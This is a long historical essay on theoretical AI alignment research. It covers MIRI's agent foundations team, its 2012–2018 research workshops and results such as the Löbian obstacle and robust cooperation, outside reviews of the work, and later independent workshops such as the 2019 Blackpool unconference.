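# Conferences and workshops among scattered theoretical alignment researchers

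## What a shared institute gave alignment theorists and why they scattered

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Most alignment research now consists of experiments on current models. Theoretical alignment is a smaller branch that relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual analysis. Agent foundations is the part of theoretical alignment that studies what agents are and how they reason, decide and hold goals.

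Abram Demski, who spent years on such problems, gives an example in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024): "when can one intelligence trust another?" Before an AI system rewrites its own code or builds a more capable successor, it needs grounds to expect that the new version will keep certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. It cannot work out in detail what the successor will do, because the successor is more intelligent, so its trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski looks for conditions under which such trust is justified. A theorem of this kind would apply both to self-modifying AI systems and to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system they cannot fully predict.

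Theoretical alignment work needs almost no equipment. Alex Altair, another researcher in the field, describes in *Agent foundations* (2025) a routine of reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair has never felt the need for an experiment. The nearest equivalents are searching for earlier papers and asking another researcher whether an idea makes sense. If colleagues are the main check on the work, their location matters a good deal, and for about a decade many of them were at one institute.

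### How MIRI's group came to an end

Agent foundations began as a research program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI recounted its history in a January 2024 strategy update. The institute started in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013. In 2017 the leadership shifted its attention to new, more engineering-heavy research directions, and agent foundations continued alongside them.

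The 2017 push did not work. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed", and some of its staff left. That verdict did not cover agent foundations, and the same update singled out new work in the area for praise. But MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. Over the next two years the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reported that MIRI was still supporting "various technical research programs". In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

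The stated reason was that, as AI capabilities advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. They had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's legal sponsorship, and decided against both. MIRI continued without most of its theorists, but lack of money does not seem to have caused their departure. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with just over two years of reserves, and MIRI (2025) put its spending for 2025 at about $7.1 million, not far below the 2020 peak of $7.7 million.

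Demski was still without funding in August 2024. He had opened a page for monthly donations and planned to continue roughly the same research. In the comments under the June newsletter, someone helping the group find a legal sponsor expected an umbrella organization for individual researchers, and reported that the team had not settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. A few theorists stayed at MIRI, whose *Team* page listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under research as of May 2026. Some people in the field had never worked there. Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, reports working independently since the beginning of 2022, at a stage comparable to the start of a PhD.

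### What an institute does for theorists

A shared institute is a standing organization whose researchers work together daily under common leadership and funding. It sets problems for them, creates collaborations among them, and passes on research judgment.

MIRI set problems partly by writing them down. Garrabrant and Demski's "Embedded Agency" laid out puzzles about agents that are part of the world they reason about, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider whole, and how it can reason without knowing everything its own beliefs imply. The list of open questions in *Agent Foundations*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, the field's main website, comes mostly from that text. MIRI's leadership could also withdraw a problem, a power that conference organizers don't have over the people who attend. When Soares and Yudkowsky lost faith in the 2017 directions,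 some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments.

During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved to fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked together in small groups. The institute reported that research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of course. This assessment comes from people who liked the arrangement, and the biggest change of course they reported was abandoning their main project. Still, it is useful to find out sooner that a project is failing. In the same year's report, MIRI also described a more conventional joint product, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

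Research judgment, which people in the field often call "taste", is the sense of which problems are worth working on and what counts as progress. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully write down, so it passes mainly through personal contact. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, began mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, in 2020, and by the end of the year each had published an analysis of an alignment question. There is no record of whatever advice Hubinger gave them about which drafts to drop, though such advice is probably most of what a mentor provides.

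Membership also had drawbacks. MIRI kept most of its research private by default, and Demski came away with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about secretive work and the impression that secrecy had slowed the research by cutting off outside feedback. The commenter looking for a sponsor first drafted an open letter against the team's removal. After talking with the team, the commenter concluded that a separate home would be healthier, because the researchers could raise their own money and choose their own agendas instead of staying in an organization that had little hope for their work.

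MIRI's staff had also noticed that good conversations were unusually frequent at small research retreats. They attributed some of this to novelty and the fixed end date but suspected there was more to it, and in 2020 they hoped to build a workplace that had the same quality every day. This is some reason to think that meetings can do part of an institute's job.

### Why it matters more in a field without a paradigm

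In many sciences, a researcher can manage without an institute of this kind. A chemist at a remote university can learn the standard problems from textbooks and see when a synthesis has failed. Referees who have never met the chemist can judge the paper.

Researchers call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic, historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field with no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, however, researchers broadly agree on which phenomena they want to understand but lack the concepts and methods to do so. Many of the group's research problems therefore consist of finding a definition. Abstract and long-term alignment research also still lacks a good home in journals and conferences, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025).

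The standard of success is the hardest part. In a published conversation about how paradigms form, Altair and Elizabeth compare agent foundations with the theory of computation. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians had an intuitive idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out, and proposed various formal definitions of it. Alan Turing then modelled a person following a procedure step by step. Other mathematicians found the model compelling even though it hadn't predicted any measurement, and later proofs showed that the rival definitions were either equivalent to it or narrower. Altair expects agent foundations to acquire a paradigm in the same way, when someone publishes a framework and readers agree that it clears up their confusion. When Elizabeth asked whether the field had got that far, Altair said no.

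A finished framework as good as Turing's can probably spread through writing alone, and his readers did not need to share a building with him. Researchers need close contact earlier, when they have only half-formed definitions and must decide which are worth another year of work. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* said that pointing a field in one direction involves "a lot of agreeing" on what is progress and what isn't. Without experiments to settle the matter, people reach such agreement largely by talking.

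Researchers who work together can also agree on something false. Altair concedes that people "can notoriously feel deconfused even when their beliefs make no sense". A long critical comment under Altair's 2025 essay goes much further, arguing that research without experimental feedback almost always fails. Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that came from mathematical or philosophical thinking, including Turing machines and information theory, and the critic replied that these succeeded only because scientists went on to test them. The exchange does not settle whether agent foundations can work, but it bears on the value of an institute, because daily contact spreads a group's mistakes as efficiently as its insights and this field has less experimental feedback to correct them.

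### What researchers thought was missing

In November 2023, seven months before the team left MIRI, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott discussed how to strengthen the field in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* They took the value of the research for granted, and they used "agent foundations" in a broad sense that went beyond MIRI's traditional reliance on logic and decision theory.

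Nora Ammann wanted wide variety in methods and assumptions, and a fairly narrow set of leading questions. Every formal approach leaves out some details of what agents are like, and nobody knows in advance which are safe to drop. Researchers who take different approaches to the same phenomenon can correct one another, but only if they talk, so the field needs places for them to meet. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emphasized small groups that build up very specific expertise over long periods and look opaque from outside. He thought much scientific progress comes from such groups, and that funders should back many of them, as a venture capitalist would. The two positions are compatible, but a week-long meeting that brings approaches into contact can't give a small group the years it needs.

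All three wanted more senior academics. Matt MacDermott suggested inverting MATS, a program in which established alignment researchers mentor newcomers. Under "Reverse MATS", a junior person who knows the alignment literature would assist an experienced scientist in, say, information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The junior partner would help by spotting familiar mistakes, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must be whatever its training rewarded. Ammann doubted that junior assistants should be central to the effort, and thought that finding senior people would take workshops, conferences and personal networks because open applications would not reach them. Gietelink Oldenziel advised that academics are persuaded by ideas rather than money, and that they have to see a problem as tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they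 already have.

MacDermott opened by asking whether agent foundations should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic field. He leaned towards bringing in many people with varied expertise, reasoning that few person-hours had gone into the subject. The three ran out of time before reaching an answer.

Reader comments on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* contained the sharpest disagreement. Ammann had warned of researchers who become absorbed in puzzles about agency and never connect them to AI risk. One commenter wanted more such puzzling, arguing that nobody yet knows the right basic concepts, so a fixed list of alignment problems will push everyone's thinking the same way. The commenter added that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday all did open-ended exploration before their theories. Another commenter offered climate science as a model. Climate scientists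 may choose their problems in order to reduce harm from climate change, but day to day they just try to understand the climate, and their journals do not reject papers for lacking an obvious use.

The climate comparison seems the best of these suggestions because it leaves room for curiosity without giving up the purpose. It also shows that somebody has to keep asking whether the chosen problem still matters for alignment. MIRI's leadership did that, and eventually answered no. Independent researchers have to ask for themselves, or leave the question to funders and whoever chooses a meeting's topic.

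### Kinds of meeting and a test for them

Theorists who work apart have several ways to meet. At a conference, organizers choose the speakers and program in advance, and the audience may be large. At an unconference, participants propose and lead most of the sessions, so the agenda depends on who turns up. Organizers of an invitation-only workshop pick a small group, usually to work on a particular set of problems. On a retreat, people live together for some days away from their workplace, with much of the time left for conversation. Real events mix these forms. MIRI's own research workshops ran from 2012 to 2018, and ILIAD, a yearly theoretical alignment conference in Berkeley, began two months after the team's departure.

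Such meetings could be pleasant and useful without replacing an institute. To replace one, they would have to serve the same three functions, and an outsider can look for evidence of each.

- **Shared problems that last between meetings.** People who met in one year should still be working on a common question the next, and others should have taken it up. A lively session that nobody returns to does not count.
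- **Joint work that would not otherwise exist.** A paper by two people who met at an event is weak evidence if they already shared an employer or a long correspondence. It is stronger if they came from different approaches and had no other occasion to meet.
- **Newcomers who acquire the standards.** Attendance figures say little here. Better evidence would be people who arrived with no background and later chose problems, or abandoned them, for reasons that experienced researchers find sound.

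The last of these is the hardest to establish because, in a pre-paradigmatic field, experienced researchers do not fully agree on the standards. MIRI's own leaders judged that alignment research, there and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly, so meetings could match what MIRI actually provided on all three counts and the field could still fall short of its goals.

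## MIRI's research workshops, 2012 to 2018

MIRI's own list, *Research Workshops*, has 27 entries from November 2012 to July 2018. At the early workshops, four to thirteen people spent a week or more trying to prove theorems together, usually in Berkeley. From 2015 on, most lasted two or three days and served a wider range of purposes.

MIRI organized the whole series, but it had little research staff of its own during the first six workshops. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI ended 2013 with five full-time staff, of whom four did administrative work and only Yudkowsky did research. It then built its research group largely from people who had attended the workshops.

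An earlier meeting and the mailing list that grew out of it were apparently enough to keep work on decision theory going for several years, without a research group to follow up. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and others met in March 2010 to discuss the subject. By MIRI's own account, much of the following years' progress on the kinds of decision theory it cared about came from the list, and most of the contributors did not work at the institute.

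In early 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to technical research, which it then called "Friendly AI research", an older name for much of what is now called alignment. MIRI (2013) described the institute as a hub for the subject and gave its workshops as the example. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said the strategy was to find people who could map the theoretical problems and the money to pay them, and the tactic was to hold research workshops.

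### Löb's theorem and the first workshop

The problem behind the first workshop is a precise version of Demski's question about when one intelligence can trust another. Suppose an AI system takes an action only after proving, within some formal system T of axioms and rules, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster, cleverer successor that follows the same rule, using the same T. It cannot list the successor's future actions, but it knows that T will contain a proof that each one is safe. To approve the successor, it has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

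The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T cannot justify that step in general, even though the original system already relies on T's proofs. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. If T proved the step for every statement, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be a statement for which T proves "if T proves P, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then P". The argument then runs inside T:

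1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then P".
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". Together with the previous line, this means that T proves P.
3. By the assumption about P, it follows that P is true.
4. So if T proves L, then P. But that is exactly what L states, which means T has now proved L.
5. T can check that proof as well, and P follows with no supposition left.

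The AI system can therefore accept its successor's proof about an action only where it could have proved the action safe itself. It cannot rely in general on a successor that finds proofs it hasn't found. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. An obvious partial solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then every generation has weaker axioms than the one before.

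Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google worked on the foundations of this for a week in November 2012. Their main result concerned a similar barrier to defining truth. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent, reasonably expressive formal language cannot contain its own definition of truth, because the definition would apply to a sentence stating its own falsehood. The four asked what happens if every sentence instead has a probability, including sentences about those probabilities.

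They required the probabilities to satisfy a reflection principle: if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, then the statement "the probability of this sentence lies between a and b" must have probability 1. This principle constrains the probability of the sentence G, "the probability of G is less than one half". If G had probability 0.3, it would be certain that the probability lay between 0.2 and 0.4, so G would be certainly true and have probability 1, which is a contradiction. If G had probability 0.8, it would be certainly false and have probability 0, which is also a contradiction. G can have probability exactly 0.5. It is then certain that the probability of G lies within any positive margin of one half, but never certain on which side, so no contradiction follows.

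Workshop participants used a fixed point theorem to prove that there is an assignment satisfying the principle for all sentences at once. The proof does not show how to compute one. It also deals with truth, whereas a self-modifying system needs grounds to rely on a successor's proofs. MIRI wrote that a similar approach might get round Löb's theorem but that nobody had explored this yet. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, reported in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians commented on the draft within hours.

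### How problems passed between the 2013 workshops

MIRI's experiment with four people succeeded, so it tried a much larger one. In April 2013 it brought twelve people together for three weeks, though only five could stay throughout. The group worked on as many open problems as it could so that MIRI could learn which were tractable and which people were likely to contribute later. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper on the Löbian obstacle, rewrote much of it because of the workshop, and published it in June.

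Another product of that workshop puts Löb's theorem to good use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then even a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin, had been working on programs that look for proofs instead. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

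Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then each program has its proof about the other, and so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this implication is enough to establish that both do cooperate. The two programs don't need to share any code beyond this rule, and a program that always defects gains nothing, because no sound system proves that it will cooperate. The April participants improved the framework, and the work became the paper "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma".

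MIRI then held smaller, week-long workshops on narrower topics. In July, eight people worked on the Löbian obstacle and on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. MIRI judged that this meeting made less progress per day than the one in April. In September, eleven people worked on decision theory and extended LaVictoire's framework. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, hosted eleven people in November for more work on logic and self-reference, and thirteen people continued this work in Berkeley in December.

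Researchers carried the question about unproved statements from one meeting to another. Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had already proposed a way of assigning probabilities to such statements when he came to the July workshop. The main result there was a proof that a method that learns to believe all the true statements of a simple kind can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complicated kind. Statements of the simple kind, such as the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, can be checked one number at a time. The claim that there is always a larger pair of twin primes is an example of the more complicated kind.

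In December, the group looked for a better method. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives a test case that Demski's proposal, the best so far, failed. Suppose that exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property. A sensible reasoner who cannot work out whether an arbitrary number in that range has the property should put the probability at 90 percent. Two of MIRI's introductory workshops in 2015 covered the same subject, as did three of the papers that outside reviewers read in 2016. Probably few workshop topics lasted longer, and some of the people who worked on this one were guests not employed by MIRI at the time.

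The December meeting also changed how MIRI recorded its results. Earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. *Research Workshops* continues to describe the July and September 2013 results as "still being written up". This time the participants used part of the workshop and the days just after it to write seven short, rough reports while the ideas were fresh. According to MIRI, several of the reports built on the July and November meetings and on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between.

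Benya Fallenstein wrote three of the seven, and one of these addresses the weakness of handing each successor a weaker system. It describes an infinite descending sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent, so the decline need not end. Yudkowsky's report, "The Procrastination Paradox", describes a danger that arises when a system trusts its future self completely. If its goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, it can reason today that its future self will see to this, and leave the button alone. It can reason the same way every day, so the button is never pressed. The other authors were Jeremy Hahn, Nisan Stiennon and Nate Soares, and neither Hahn nor Soares had been to an earlier workshop in the series. A senior researcher might well have left such notes unpublished. Releasing them in rough form made them available to people who had not attended and gave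 new participants something to show after a week.

### Why MIRI stopped mixing newcomers with veterans

Muehlhauser's review of 2013 listed three goals for the year's workshops and written descriptions of open problems: to find people to hire, to expose researchers to the subject, and to make progress on the problems. He counted 35 participants at the five workshops and seven visitors who came only for the first day. Fifteen participants had a doctorate, nine in mathematics, and three held a faculty post. When MIRI asked first-time guests how happy they were to have come, their median rating was 8.5 out of 10, which is some evidence that they enjoyed the other participants' company but little evidence of what they learned.

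He was satisfied with the hiring and the progress, but the exposure had led to less independent work than he had hoped. The guests were bright, but almost all were under 30 and had published little. He wrote that more experienced people would know related results and productive research tactics, and be better at writing for peer review. He had also found that the top researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was too informal or unclear to be worth reading.

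His other lesson was that the people who contributed most thought about the problems as alignment problems, while others could work all day on something that seemed very close and produce nothing of use. This was true even though many of the problems could be stated as ordinary problems in logic or computer science, with no mention of AI, and he could find earlier academic work related to every one of them. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) added that the most productive contributors had read Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and gave this as one reason to publish the essays as a book. If the essays did help, MIRI could teach some of its research judgment through writing. But people who enjoyed the essays were also more likely to share Yudkowsky's view of which problems mattered, so the pattern may only show who got along with MIRI.

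By mid-2014 MIRI had concluded that newcomers found it hard to contribute at its research workshops. They needed better tutorials and more time with the problems than the day or two of introduction at the start of each meeting. MIRI therefore separated newcomers from veterans, and only people who had attended earlier workshops could join the one in May 2014, a nine-day meeting on decision theory and self-modifying agents. MIRI held no other research workshops that year because, according to its *2014 review* (2015), the staff wanted time to write up existing results and to recruit.

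MIRI started to fund local groups for newcomers. Scott Garrabrant and some friends had wanted to hold their own small MIRI-style workshops, and MIRI suggested the name MIRIx, after the independently run TEDx events. MIRI opened the program to others in May 2014. According to MIRI (2014), a MIRIx workshop could be a few friends reading papers, eating snacks and scribbling on whiteboards, or several days of research on one problem. By early 2015, 14 groups were active and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop.

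*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes one of these meetings in detail. Four people, none of them from MIRI, met for a day at the University of Waterloo in Canada in February 2015. They read a paper by Christiano on reasoning about mathematics without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs, and worked out why its updating rule used a particular measure of distance. Sam Eisenstat showed the others why certain methods of assigning probabilities, closely related to one Fallenstein had proposed, were "dogmatic", and conjectured that Fallenstein's was too. He concluded that the group mostly needed to learn first-order logic, and offered to lecture on it. Three months later, he attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley.

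That workshop was the first of six introductory ones between May and August 2015. Each lasted three days and had nine to eleven people, including MIRI's own researchers. Three were on decision theory, two on uncertainty about mathematics, and one on reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. MIRI invited promising applicants and people who had done well in MIRIx groups. Guests started projects at the workshops and later wrote most of them up as posts on a research forum.

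### Workshops as recruitment

MIRI was open about looking for staff. Its web page for MIRIx listed finding people to hire and people to invite to the main workshops among the program's purposes. In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI wrote that it would put recruiting ahead of building a field where the two conflicted, because the research was best done full-time and only MIRI offered full-time jobs doing it.

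The participant lists show that some guests later joined MIRI. Each date on the right is either when MIRI hired a former guest or when a workshop first listed them under MIRI's name.

| Researcher | Early appearance as a guest | At MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013, Bristol University | hired April 2014 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013, Google | hired April 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013, University of Wisconsin | hired March 2015 |
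| Jessica Taylor | April 2013, Stanford | by August 2016 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013, UC Berkeley | by August 2016 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015, UCLA | by August 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013, University of Southern California | signed on by October 2016 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015, Twitter | by November 2017 |

Soares joined MIRI's staff the fastest, four months after the December 2013 meeting, and later ran the institute. Before he could attend a workshop, he had to work through several textbooks from MIRI's online list of recommended courses. Demski took a little over three years to join, and attended two workshops as a guest from a university before he did. Eisenstat kept attending workshops as he moved from Twitter to UC Berkeley to Google.

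The workshops deserve only part of the credit for this. MIRI also hosted promising people for a few days or weeks, including Demski and Garrabrant in 2014, and some of the eight were writing about MIRI's problems before anyone invited them. The 2013 figures are more informative because they include strangers. Between June and the end of that year, MIRI received 227 serious applications and marked 60 applicants as promising. Of these, 23 attended a workshop, and about half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI. A mailing list would probably have reached fewer such people, and MIRI would have learned less about what they were like to work with for a week.

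Recruitment was also the function that depended most on having an institute. After a good workshop, MIRI could offer a guest a salary and colleagues working on the same problems. A conference for independent researchers can introduce them to each other, but their funding has to come from elsewhere.

### What outsiders thought of the work

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had been a guest in April 2013, disagreed with MIRI on three points in the October 2013 conversation, which also included Dario Amodei and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. He did not accept that reflection, a system's ability to reason about itself, was a widely recognized problem in AI. He doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the work. He was also less convinced than MIRI that safety had to be built in from the start, since more technical work on safety would let people add it later in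 a system's development.

Yudkowsky answered the last point by arguing that a self-modifying system is a special case. Every change it makes to its own code could permanently distort its purpose, and becoming superintelligent would alter conditions that no earlier test had varied. He trusted a statistical guarantee only for new cases drawn from the same source as the tested ones. Steinhardt objected that MIRI seemed to want a theorem-prover where some kind of statistical testing might be enough. Muehlhauser replied that a safe system would use both, along with redundant hardware, much as engineers do for a Mars probe. The disagreement was about whether the workshops' theorems mattered, and Steinhardt didn't dispute that they were correct.

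Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, made a more systematic judgment in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, with a preference for work by newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Every named author of the four written papers had at some point come to a MIRI workshop as an outsider, so the reviews can be read as a test of the people the workshops had brought in.

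The best-reviewed paper was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge specialist in theorem-proving software. Both had attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. Their program deals with a version of the Löbian obstacle in which a system that can survive n rounds of checking its own replacements approves a replacement that can survive n − 1. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the result an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried it on real self-updating software. The paper is the best candidate in the workshop series for joint work that would not otherwise exist, since it needed MIRI's problem and Kumar's skills, though it is unclear whether the two first met in Oxford.

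Reviewers were much less enthusiastic about two papers on predicting the results of long calculations. One paper gives a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements so that the probabilities eventually respect the logical relations between the statements. A reviewer objected that the method takes impossibly long to run, and that anyone who has to stop it early can't tell how close the current answer is to the final one. The same reviewer thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other paper is about forecasts whose outcomes arrive after ever longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof and complained that the paper reinvented an existing framework. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

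Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. Muehlhauser had raised much the same concern in his 2013 review, where he wished for guests who knew the related results and how to write for referees. MIRI had since hired several of its young guests but still lacked people to supervise them.

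In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares admitted that the proof was lax, and Taylor posted clarifications. He also agreed that neither of the two papers was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them because one method respected logic, the other learned from patterns, and the simplest versions of the two did not fit together. The attempt to combine them had just led to logical induction, a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which Garrabrant and others at MIRI were about to publish. Open Philanthropy's academics had not reviewed that result because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential.

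He did not concede every point. When a reviewer asked why the delays paper hadn't used the standard method of weighting forecasters by their past success, he answered that the paper contained an example built specifically to defeat that method. He defended unusual tools by pointing to their results. One result was a proof by Critch, another guest at the April 2013 workshop, that realistic programs with different code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. The proof came three years after the workshop and addressed LaVictoire's problem from it.

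The advisers mainly doubted the work's relevance. One argued that an AI system could judge its own reliability from the same sort of evidence people use, and would never meet the Löbian obstacle. Soares agreed that this was a reasonable intuition and said MIRI wanted to turn it into mathematics. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of system was built first. Reviewing individual papers could not have settled either question.

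MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky had explained that the ideas most useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think obvious in hindsight. This argument has some merit, but it is also convenient for a research group to believe, and it makes outside criticism nearly useless as a check. The reviewers' record is ambiguous. Christiano and Steinhardt both advised Open Philanthropy, and Christiano, one of the original four workshop participants, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Daniel Dewey, who had attended two workshops in 2013 and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy still remained unconvinced and was not confident that it fully understood the work.

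Soares thought that choosing which puzzles to pursue depended on mathematical intuition, and that passing on the reasoning behind such intuitions "turns out to be really difficult". If he was right, a workshop of a few days could introduce guests to MIRI's problems without necessarily conveying why MIRI cared about them. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, although a full endorsement would have meant about $1.5 million a year. A year later, it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017).

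### Machine learning and the end of the series

MIRI held ten workshops in 2016, more than in any other year. Two brought veterans back to work on agent foundations. One, whose participants included Fallenstein and Kumar, was about systems that model themselves in theorem-proving software. Four were part of a colloquium series where people from universities and companies such as Google and IBM discussed transparency, robustness, the specification of preferences, and agents that interact with other agents. The remaining three were for people with a background in machine learning, as was another in April 2017. MIRI had announced a second research agenda in that area in May 2016.

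Many people who attended the later workshops went on to become prominent in alignment research outside MIRI, though a weekend workshop can hardly explain their careers. Jan Leike, who came in 2013 and 2015, later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 he also wrote a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein on how agents can learn to predict one another when each is modeling the others. Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks attended the April 2017 workshop.

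The cost of the workshops is hard to separate from MIRI's other spending. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) reports $250,000 over three years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, for workshops and a few person-years of research. MIRI spent $1.65 million in total in 2015. It had enough administrative staff that researchers didn't have to plan events, and it also hired a contractor to help organize the workshops in the summer of 2015. An independent researcher who wants to hold a meeting has to find the money and organizing help from scratch, which takes time away from research.

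MIRI's priorities were changing by the end of 2017. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. The workshops became less frequent, and the last two were about relations with other groups. In November 2017, ten people, including Christiano and Wei Dai, spent a weekend discussing where Christiano's research overlapped with MIRI's. In July 2018, MIRI interns met interns from UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

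Evan Hubinger and Alex Appel were among the MIRI participants at that last workshop. Appel had first come in March 2017, as a student from the University of Nevada, to a workshop for people who had not worked much with MIRI. By 2020, Hubinger was mentoring newcomers, and Appel was developing infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy, who had been a guest at one of the introductory workshops in 2015. The local MIRIx groups continued for several years after the main series ended, until MIRI discontinued MIRIx in 2024.

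## Small workshops between 2019 and 2024

After MIRI's last research workshop in July 2018, individual researchers and small groups did more of the organizing, with whatever venue and money they could find. There is enough public record to trace the results of an unconference in 2019, a summit in 2023 and a pair of workshops in 2024. Of these, only the summit led to a lasting research program, and much of the work for that program began before the summit.

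### The Blackpool unconference of August 2019

Linda Linsefors, a former MIRI intern who had studied AI safety independently for about two years, held the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU) at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, from 22 to 25 August 2019. The hotel had space for sessions of about 20 people. According to *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August*, participants paid what they liked, and the cost price was £10 a day. Linsefors wanted high-level discussion, so she required participants to have some previous involvement in the field. *TAISU* (2019) lists MIRI's summer fellows program as one example of sufficient involvement.

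Participants planned the sessions by pinning pieces of paper to an empty calendar. On the third morning Linsefors cleared the calendar and they filled it again, so that ideas from the first two days could get more time. *TAISU 2019 Field Report* (2019), by an attendee who had thought about AI safety for nearly 20 years, describes presenting ideas for about 15 minutes each and then taking questions and objections. One idea was a variation on "AI safety via debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. While working out the details, the attendee realized that the variation would not fix the general weaknesses of debate, and planned to drop it. Researchers seldom publish decisions like this, though they are an important part of research judgment.

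In the days before the unconference, Linsefors and Davide Zagami led a workshop for beginners at the hotel, sponsored by MIRI. Linsefors chose not to teach existing ideas first. Participants spent one day sketching their own solutions to AI safety and the next filling gaps in their knowledge with impromptu talks, then sketched solutions again. Two of the least experienced people proposed "compassionate" AI. The veteran attendee tried to work out what that would require, and arrived back at much of the original argument for Friendly AI, with a renewed belief in MIRI-style decision theory. MIRI had separated newcomers from veterans at its 2014 workshops, but in Blackpool newcomers could contribute by asking naive questions, which is easier than proving theorems.

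The attendee claimed that three days at such a workshop would be worthwhile even for senior researchers. A doctoral student in machine learning doubted this and expected most of the benefit to go to other people. The attendee replied that the events had helped with problems that had been stuck for months, and recommended about one a year even to people with good colleagues nearby. But the attendee normally had only about 15 hours a week for the subject, so some of the benefit may have come simply from working on it full-time for several days.

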